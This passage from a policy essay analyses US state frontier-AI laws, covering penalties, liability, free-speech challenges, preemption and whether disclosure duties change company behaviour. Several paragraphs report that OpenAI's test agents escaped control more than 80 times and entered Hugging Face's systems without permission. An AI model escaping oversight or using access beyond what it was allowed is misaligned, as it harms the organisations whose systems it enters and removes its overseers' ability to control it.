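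SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a developer publishes its framework 100 days late, the state could treat that as one violation or as 100. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so the same delay could cost up to $100 million. New York sets a $1,000-a-day penalty for not filing a disclosure statement, so a court might infer that its legislature did not intend to count other violations by the day.

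The New York State Senate text, like SB 53, applies its main fine only to large frontier developers. California may be able to reach smaller ones through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that break other laws. LawAI, a legal research group, expects the state to enforce AB 2013 the same way. That law requires developers to disclose training data but has no penalty clause of its own. A drafter could avoid this uncertainty by adding a smaller fine for smaller developers.

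Private citizens cannot sue for any of these fines, so someone who thinks a framework is inadequate can only complain to officials.

### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, neither of which seeks the fine under SB 53.

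The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

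His other claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI could reply that the known victims were particular organisations and that the wider danger never materialised. It told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

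Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people deceived, which could make the penalty far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more to the company than the penalty.

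SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so its narrow list of reportable incidents did not prevent this suit. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta had to seek the facts by subpoena, and that his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. A wider reporting duty would have entitled the state to basic facts about each incident within days.

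Other states have also used general laws. At least eight had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and asked the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

New York announced its enforcement unit the day after California sued. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which starts in January, and provide technical expertise to other investigations. The Attorney General's office has also encouraged AI employees to come forward with complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In California, Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative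 technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Prosecutors need technical staff to determine whether a developer broke a technical promise or only described it badly.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the tests from which the companies' agents escaped, because it exempts research. That argument is stronger for the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU at the time.

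### What compliance does to liability

A developer that obeys SB 53 or the RAISE Act can still be liable for harm, because neither law changes victims' existing rights. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as a criminal who misused its model.

The documents these laws require could help either side in a negligence case. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every model for biological dangers, but releases one without the test. If a terrorist uses that model to make a pathogen and the victims' families sue, the families can use the framework to show that the developer foresaw the danger and thought the test a sensible precaution. They would still have to prove that the test would have found the dangerous ability and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

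If the developer had run the test and found nothing, its own lawyers would show the jury the framework and argue that the company had studied the risk, then adopted and followed the precautions that other developers use. The families could reply that the whole industry tests too little, just as a court found in 1932 that tugboat owners in general had been too slow to adopt radios.

American courts generally accept a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but do not treat them as the legal standard. Otherwise a company with ambitious rules could be worse off than one with none. Breaking a statute is more serious. In California, it can create a presumption of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer would argue that SB 53 is about disclosure, while plaintiffs would point to the clause that requires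 developers to follow their own frameworks.

After an accident, a developer may worry that tightening its safety framework will look like an admission of fault. Courts usually do not let victims use a later safety improvement to prove earlier carelessness. But SB 53 requires the developer to publish a justification for any material change, and some courts protect only the improvement itself, not the company's explanation of what went wrong. A legislature that wants candid justifications could also keep them from being used this way.

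Safe harbours change the outcome of such cases much more. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield a frontier developer from liability for very large disasters if the developer had published its safety and transparency documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This proposal is separate from SB 315, which became law.

| Approach | Example | If a developer that complied is sued |
|---|---|---|
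| Leave other laws intact | SB 53, RAISE Act | The court weighs its compliance with all the other evidence |
| Make an audit relevant evidence | California's SB 813 | The audit may help either side but does not decide the case |
| Grant a safe harbour | Illinois's SB 3444 (proposed) | The developer wins unless it was reckless or intended the harm |

Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, skips a cheap test, and 100 people die. Ordinary negligence law could make it pay $1 billion, at $10 million per death. Under SB 3444, it would owe none of that if it had published the required documents.

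Supporters of safe harbours reasonably point out that juries judge with hindsight, the field has few agreed standards, and a single verdict could bankrupt a company that did everything experts recommended. But a developer can meet a duty to publish by describing a weak safety programme, so the public would give up a lot for very little. A safe harbour makes more sense when an independent verifier has judged the developer's safeguards adequate. Even then, a drafter could make the protection a presumption that victims can overcome with evidence that the verifier missed something.

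### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak, and it protects companies too. A law that makes a developer publish information about its models therefore has to pass one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government has to show |
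|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other requirements to say something specific | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

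Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review but few laws survive strict scrutiny, so the result often depends on whether a court considers the required speech commercial and the topic controversial. Companies have had more success arguing that a topic is controversial since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling about pregnancy centres. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk.

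In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), California lost an appeal over a law that required large social media companies to report on how they moderate content, including hate speech, radicalisation and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied strict scrutiny and reversed a ruling that had let the state enforce the law. The court suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies, but this law also made them take positions on categories chosen by the state. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) welcomed the ruling and noted that California had presented the law as a pure transparency measure.

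AB 2013, the first major test for AI, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his doubts about xAI's suggestion that the information would be useless to consumers. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

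xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in the company's favour could endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They cited their court's recent rulings on disclosures about drug prices and climate change.

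The climate ruling, issued nine days earlier, is probably the best guide to what a frontier law can require. The court let California make large companies report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, or on the financial risks that climate change poses to the company, probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished past emissions, which are facts, from risk reports, which require predictions and value judgments about a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the case returns to the trial court.

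On that reasoning, requiring the basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and intended uses, should be fairly safe from constitutional challenge. Requiring a safety framework is more vulnerable. *X Corp.* suggests a state can require a company to describe its own policies, but SB 53 also makes a developer write a framework and address ten matters that the state chose.

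Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are the part of these laws most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A developer could argue that the summaries are predictions about a contested danger, organised around the government's definition of catastrophe. California could reply that SB 53 requires only a summary of assessments the company has already made about its own product, and that customers may want to know whether the product is dangerous. The climate reports, by contrast, concerned how outside events might affect the company. I don't expect either argument to settle the matter before an appeals court hears a case on SB 53 itself.

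Confidential reports raise the same problem. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their products pose to children. The state had pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court held that requiring companies to write them still compelled speech.

The best general argument for the companies is that if a disclosure counted as commercial speech merely because it was useful, a legislature could make companies report on almost anything. Judge Mark Bennett, who sat on the *X Corp.* panel, dissented in part from the climate ruling. He would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions because he did not think a disclosure became commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

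The states' best argument is that buyers cannot judge a product when only its maker knows what is in it. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label and notes that food companies fought nutrition labels for decades. *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further and defends such laws on free-speech grounds, because they help accurate information reach the public. This argument works best for facts about products on sale and is harder to apply to an internal model that no customer can buy.

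Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect each disclosure to a product. For example, a law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran, who ran them and the scores, but not to state whether the risk is acceptable. Putting factual and predictive requirements in separate clauses and including a severability clause, as New York did, would let a court strike one part and leave the rest. Letting developers redact trade secrets, as the frontier laws do, helps counter xAI's other argument, that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation.

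The judges in the climate case also noted that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. By the same logic, a duty to test models or fix dangerous ones may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to publish opinions about them, even though disclosure may seem gentler to a legislature.

### State laws and a national rule

Congress can displace state AI laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the officials considered burdensome, and to consider federal rules that would displace state laws.

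States led by both parties have resisted federal preemption of their AI laws. In July 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That November, 36 attorneys general, including those of Utah, Indiana and South Carolina, opposed adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, from the California Attorney General's Office. In December, California's attorney general and 23 others objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into preempting state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

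Congressional proposals have since paired federal requirements for AI developers with limits on state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would displace many state rules on the subjects it covers, such as safety frameworks, incident reports and audits.

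The wording of a preemption clause can matter as much as the federal duties that come with it. California is suing OpenAI under laws that apply to every business. A clause limited to state rules written for frontier developers would probably not affect that suit, while one that displaced any state action "relating to" AI development might end it. The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers, so employees would lose protection if its clause displaced California's rules.

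The case for one national rule on AI is fairly strong. A developer trains one model and offers it across the country, so one state's rule can affect everyone. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and hacking that a state office lacks. Separate state rules can also multiply costs. If five states each required a separate $5 million annual audit, a developer would pay $25 million a year, which is 0.125% of revenue for a $20 billion company but 5% for one with $500 million.

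The states have mostly copied one another so far, but their laws differ enough to learn from. Within a few years, it should be possible to compare New York's more detailed frameworks with California's and to see what auditors in Illinois find. Congress could then copy whatever worked. If it passed a law now, it would have to guess what works, and it might take years to correct the law.

A federal law could set minimum requirements and let states add to them, as Amodei has proposed. This would protect people in states without their own laws, but developers would still face several sets of rules. Congress could reduce that burden by requiring states to accept a federal audit or report wherever federal and state requirements overlap.

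SB 53 and New York's act let developers meet their incident reporting duties by complying with a designated federal standard. New York keeps some control because a developer that chooses the federal standard and breaks it also violates the state act, so the state can still seek a fine even if federal officials do nothing. If the federal government later weakens the standard so that it is no longer equivalent to New York's, the state office must withdraw the designation, and developers must again report under New York's rule.

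## Whether such duties change behaviour

It will take years to compare the states' frontier laws, but researchers have studied similar duties in other industries since the 1990s. Some required companies to write plans, and others to publish information. A few clearly changed what companies did, and at least one had very little visible effect.

### Pollution plans and pollution figures

The closest test of management-based regulation comes from American factories. Fourteen states passed planning laws on toxic chemicals like the one in Massachusetts. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared changes at manufacturing plants in those states with changes elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The extra cut was roughly 30%, but it faded after about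 six years, perhaps because plants had by then made the cheap improvements.

Comparing changes accounts for permanent differences between plants, but not for other steps a state may take when it passes a planning law, such as inspecting factories more often. The plants also reported their own releases, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. Bennear later estimated that up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts might come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold. A developer that keeps its next model just under 10^26 operations would drop out of the frontier laws' reports in the same way.

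Bennear's data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Factories must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures, but the law does not limit the amount. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. On its own, that fall is weak evidence that reporting changed behaviour, because factories everywhere started reporting at once and other pollution rules were tightening.

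The political scientist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day its first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then found that the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

Some of the reported improvement may not have happened. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match cleaner air. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on how well regulators can verify them. The same problem will affect AI incident reports. If California received twice as many next year, the cause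 might be more incidents or more honest reporting.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants displayed by the door. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) studied thousands of restaurants before and after the change, using the different dates on which cities in the county made display compulsory. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and diners began to favour cleaner restaurants. Hospital admissions for illnesses usually caused by food fell by about 20%.

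Later work weakened the most important of these results. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found that a salmonella outbreak in Southern California had raised hospital admissions before grading began, so admissions would probably have fallen anyway. With better data, they found little evidence that grading reduced illness. Jin and Leslie had already noticed that suspiciously many restaurants scored just above 90, the minimum for an A, which suggests that some inspectors were generous.

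So the grades probably changed restaurants' scores but may not have made anyone healthier. A developer could similarly improve its published test results without making its models safer.

### Slavery statements and platform audits

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains, but they may lawfully state that they have done nothing. The act sets no fine, though ministers can ask a court to order a company to publish. In 2019 an official review cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Ministers had not taken any of them to court by then.

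Counting published statements doesn't show whether the companies went on to reduce forced labour in their supply chains, and nobody has good enough figures to tell. Publication rates should be higher under SB 53, because it covers only a handful of well-known companies and anyone can notice a missing document. But the British experience gives little reason to expect that publishing a statement will, by itself, change what a company does.

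The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. The first 19 services made their assessments in 2023, but most of the public reports appeared only in November 2024. Auditors found breaches, though some gave no opinion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. Civil society groups complained that the assessments contained little data on whether the companies' safeguards worked.

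The duty to assess has changed at least one product. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok stopped it within days and by August had made a binding commitment not to bring it back. This is only one case, but the cause is unusually clear. TikTok had to assess the risk before launch, and a regulator noticed that it hadn't and had the power to stop the product.

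### When disclosure works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. Lawmakers have to ask for the right information, companies have to gather it and present it clearly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and act on it. If each of those six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would succeed only 26% of the time (0.8^6). People who face hundreds of disclosures also ignore most of them. Failed disclosure can do harm too, because legislators who have required a document may feel they have dealt with the problem.

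Their main examples are documents for ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as mortgage papers and medical consent forms. Few chatbot users will read a frontier developer's 100-page safety framework. But journalists, rivals, business customers and officials do read these frameworks, and one careful reader can be enough to start an investigation.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) were more hopeful, arguing in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in choices they already make, and when companies notice those choices and respond. A diner choosing between two restaurants can use a hygiene grade immediately. By contrast, hardly anyone knew what to do differently when the colour changed in the terrorism alert system that the US government introduced in 2002. A statement that a model's catastrophic risk is "low" gives people similarly little guidance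 on what to do.

Both accounts predict failure when readers cannot use the information, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The cases above point to four conditions for success.

| Duty | Measured outcome | Who could act on it | Who checks it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Investors, neighbours, officials | Federal officials, lightly | Yearly |
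| Restaurant grades | Inspection score | Diners | County inspectors award it | Every inspection |
| Modern slavery statements | None | Investors and customers, in theory | No routine check | Yearly |
| Digital Services Act | Varies, often none | European Commission | Paid auditors | Yearly |
| SB 53 | None | Attorney General, business customers, the press | No routine outside check | Each release; frameworks at least yearly |

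AI does not meet the condition of having a measured outcome for catastrophic risk, which matters most, because that risk has no equivalent of pounds of mercury. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes a pessimistic view of testing in its title. Narrower outcomes can be measured, such as how often a safeguard fails against a standard set of attacks, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish the same measures.

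AI partly meets the condition that the audience for disclosures can act on them. A bank can switch to another developer, and an insurer can ask for better safeguards. But a bank mostly cares about its own data and losses, while most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer.

**Checks on accuracy.** AI largely fails this condition, since only Illinois requires audits and they cover only compliance.

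**Repeat reporting.** AI meets this condition best, because developers must report again with every new frontier model. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, so this year's document may not be comparable with last year's.

### What developers have published

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The benchmark was demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study did not measure whether companies kept the commitments in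 their frameworks.

Nobody seems to have published a similar study scoring frameworks against SB 53's ten matters. The closest is *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), which splits each framework into individual commitments, traces them from one version to the next, and checks whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each material change. Six of the revisions it traces were published after 1 January 2026.

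| New version | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The last column shows the share of material changes that a company's account either omitted or mentioned only vaguely. For Anthropic, that is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%. Vague mentions can mislead. For example, Google DeepMind once described its capability levels as "sharpened" in a revision that removed the figure "2x" from a threshold about AI speeding up research.

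SB 53 requires companies to justify changes, but their accounts of those changes were no clearer in 2026 than before. The share of changes that companies did not fully identify was 60% in the three earlier revisions that came with an account and 67% in the five later ones. With so few documents, the rise could easily be chance, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it.

It is also hard to tell whether the frameworks got stronger or weaker overall. Before 2026, 78% of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, and since then 72% have. But the six recent revisions also added 121 commitments, 57 of them Meta's. In total, those revisions strengthened or added 166 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 117. This count gives the loss of a pledge to pause the same weight as the loss of a minor reporting promise. It also overstates Naver's additions, because only an English summary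 of the South Korean company's earlier framework is public.

The xAI row may matter legally. SB 53 required the company to publish a justification if the document is its statutory framework and the 44 changes amount to a material modification. Zhu found no explanation of any kind for the changes.

An important weakness of Zhu's study is that language models did much of the first coding and all of the independent rechecking. Their codings matched closely on which changes were material, but less closely on whether a company had properly announced them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would take little work and make his measurement largely unnecessary.

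### What the indexes show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies' overall safety practices on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Seven outside experts reviewed public evidence and companies' survey answers, covering 37 indicators in six areas.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
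| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Among the five American companies, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies with earlier grades, two grades fell and one stayed the same. These results show no sign that SB 53 had a large effect on overall safety practice in its first five months. But the Chinese companies are a poor comparison group because the law does not apply only to American companies, and the index also measures many things SB 53 does not cover.

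The grades depend heavily on judgment because reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are secret. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one reviewer runs the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

The index's written findings are more informative than its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute concluded that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The same companies, except xAI, had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as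 capabilities grow* (2026), this showed the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

The latest figures on openness in general only provide a baseline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their models and business practices. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though changes to the indicators make the two years hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. It concludes that openness depended mainly on each company's priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. If a disclosure law works, it should change that, and the gap between the most and least open companies should narrow on the subjects it covers.

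### What the laws themselves changed

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers adding sections on manipulation, misalignment and self-replicating models to their frameworks during 2025, before the law applied. According to CSIS, the stricter state bills failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such a law should have little effect on the companies that already led the field. Its main benefit would be to keep them from weakening their practices and to bring other companies up to their level.

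A few changes clearly come from the state laws. Zhu notes that the rule on updates in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework follows SB 53 almost word for word. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to align with all three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Both companies already had safety policies, so the new documents made some promises legally binding without necessarily changing what engineers did.

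The EU's Code of Practice makes it harder to credit the state laws with anything more. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, so they would have needed a largely similar framework even without California's SB 53. New material on harmful manipulation fits the code better than SB 53, which does not list that risk. But the code has companies send their full frameworks to officials, while SB 53 makes companies publish theirs. This may help explain why Mistral, which signed the code, had no full public framework when the Future of Life Institute reviewed the company.

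Meta is the company whose behaviour state law is most likely to have changed. It refused to sign the EU's code of practice, yet its 2026 framework added more commitments than any other revision Zhu traced, and its grade improved. But the EU's AI Act could also explain the change, because it applies to Meta whether or not the company signs the code, and the Commission's power to fine companies was about to take effect.

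Some of the most useful disclosures of 2026, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, went beyond what SB 53 requires.

### A comparison that would show an effect

Comparing companies above and below the legal thresholds is a weak test of whether these duties change behaviour, because there are too few companies and the large ones differ from the small ones in many other ways. Comparing California with New York will not help much either if developers publish the same framework everywhere.

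There are more model releases than companies, and each release can be checked against a clear deadline, because SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release. Before the law, companies sometimes published late. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and xAI published a model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after release. A researcher could record the delay for every major release since 2024 and check whether delays shrank after 1 January 2026. Suppose 10 of 20 releases had an adequate report on time before that date and 18 of 20 did afterwards. If releases were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 1.4% of the time. Releases by the same company are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker than this figure suggests. Since the EU's code sends its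 model reports to officials, a rise in punctual public reports would be stronger evidence for an effect of the American laws than for an effect of the code.

Anthropic offers an even closer comparison, because most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 threshold. If its reports on those models are as detailed and punctual as its reports on those above the threshold, SB 53 is probably not the reason for the reports' quality. Anthropic has not published which models are above the threshold, but it could tell the state.

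Neither method would show whether models became safer. Finding that out would require outsiders to test each new model's safeguards in the same way for several years, ideally starting before a law applies. A state could also choose half the transparency reports at random for a detailed check and tell developers in advance which ones it had chosen. If the chosen reports were more accurate than the rest, that would show that checking improves accuracy, much as the auditing experiment in Gujarat did.

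### Three readings of the first year

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and defend it mainly as a way to produce evidence for the laws they think should follow. They want California to get more information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that improves itself. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute also considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

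By that standard, the public cannot yet judge SB 53, because California's first annual reports are not due until January 2027. If those reports contain almost nothing, the argument that the law produces evidence will look much weaker.

Other critics argue that the law produces paperwork without restraining companies. Stanford Law School compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Both judged the text before there was much practice to examine, but the weakened pledges of 2026 fit their criticism. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such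 policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate limits on returns. Nobody can observe how much further companies would have retreated without the law.

The third reading is that these laws impose costs without benefits. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal statute. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* warns that differing state rules could slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up, and could damage the banks and pension funds that have invested in AI.

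This argument is stronger against dozens of conflicting laws than against three that are mostly alike. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost developers, but the law does not make them wait before releasing a model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that employed 20 people full-time on compliance, at $500,000 each, would spend $10 million a year, or 0.05% of its revenue. The cost is probably low, and the law's effect on behaviour hard to find, because the leading companies were already doing most of what the law requires.
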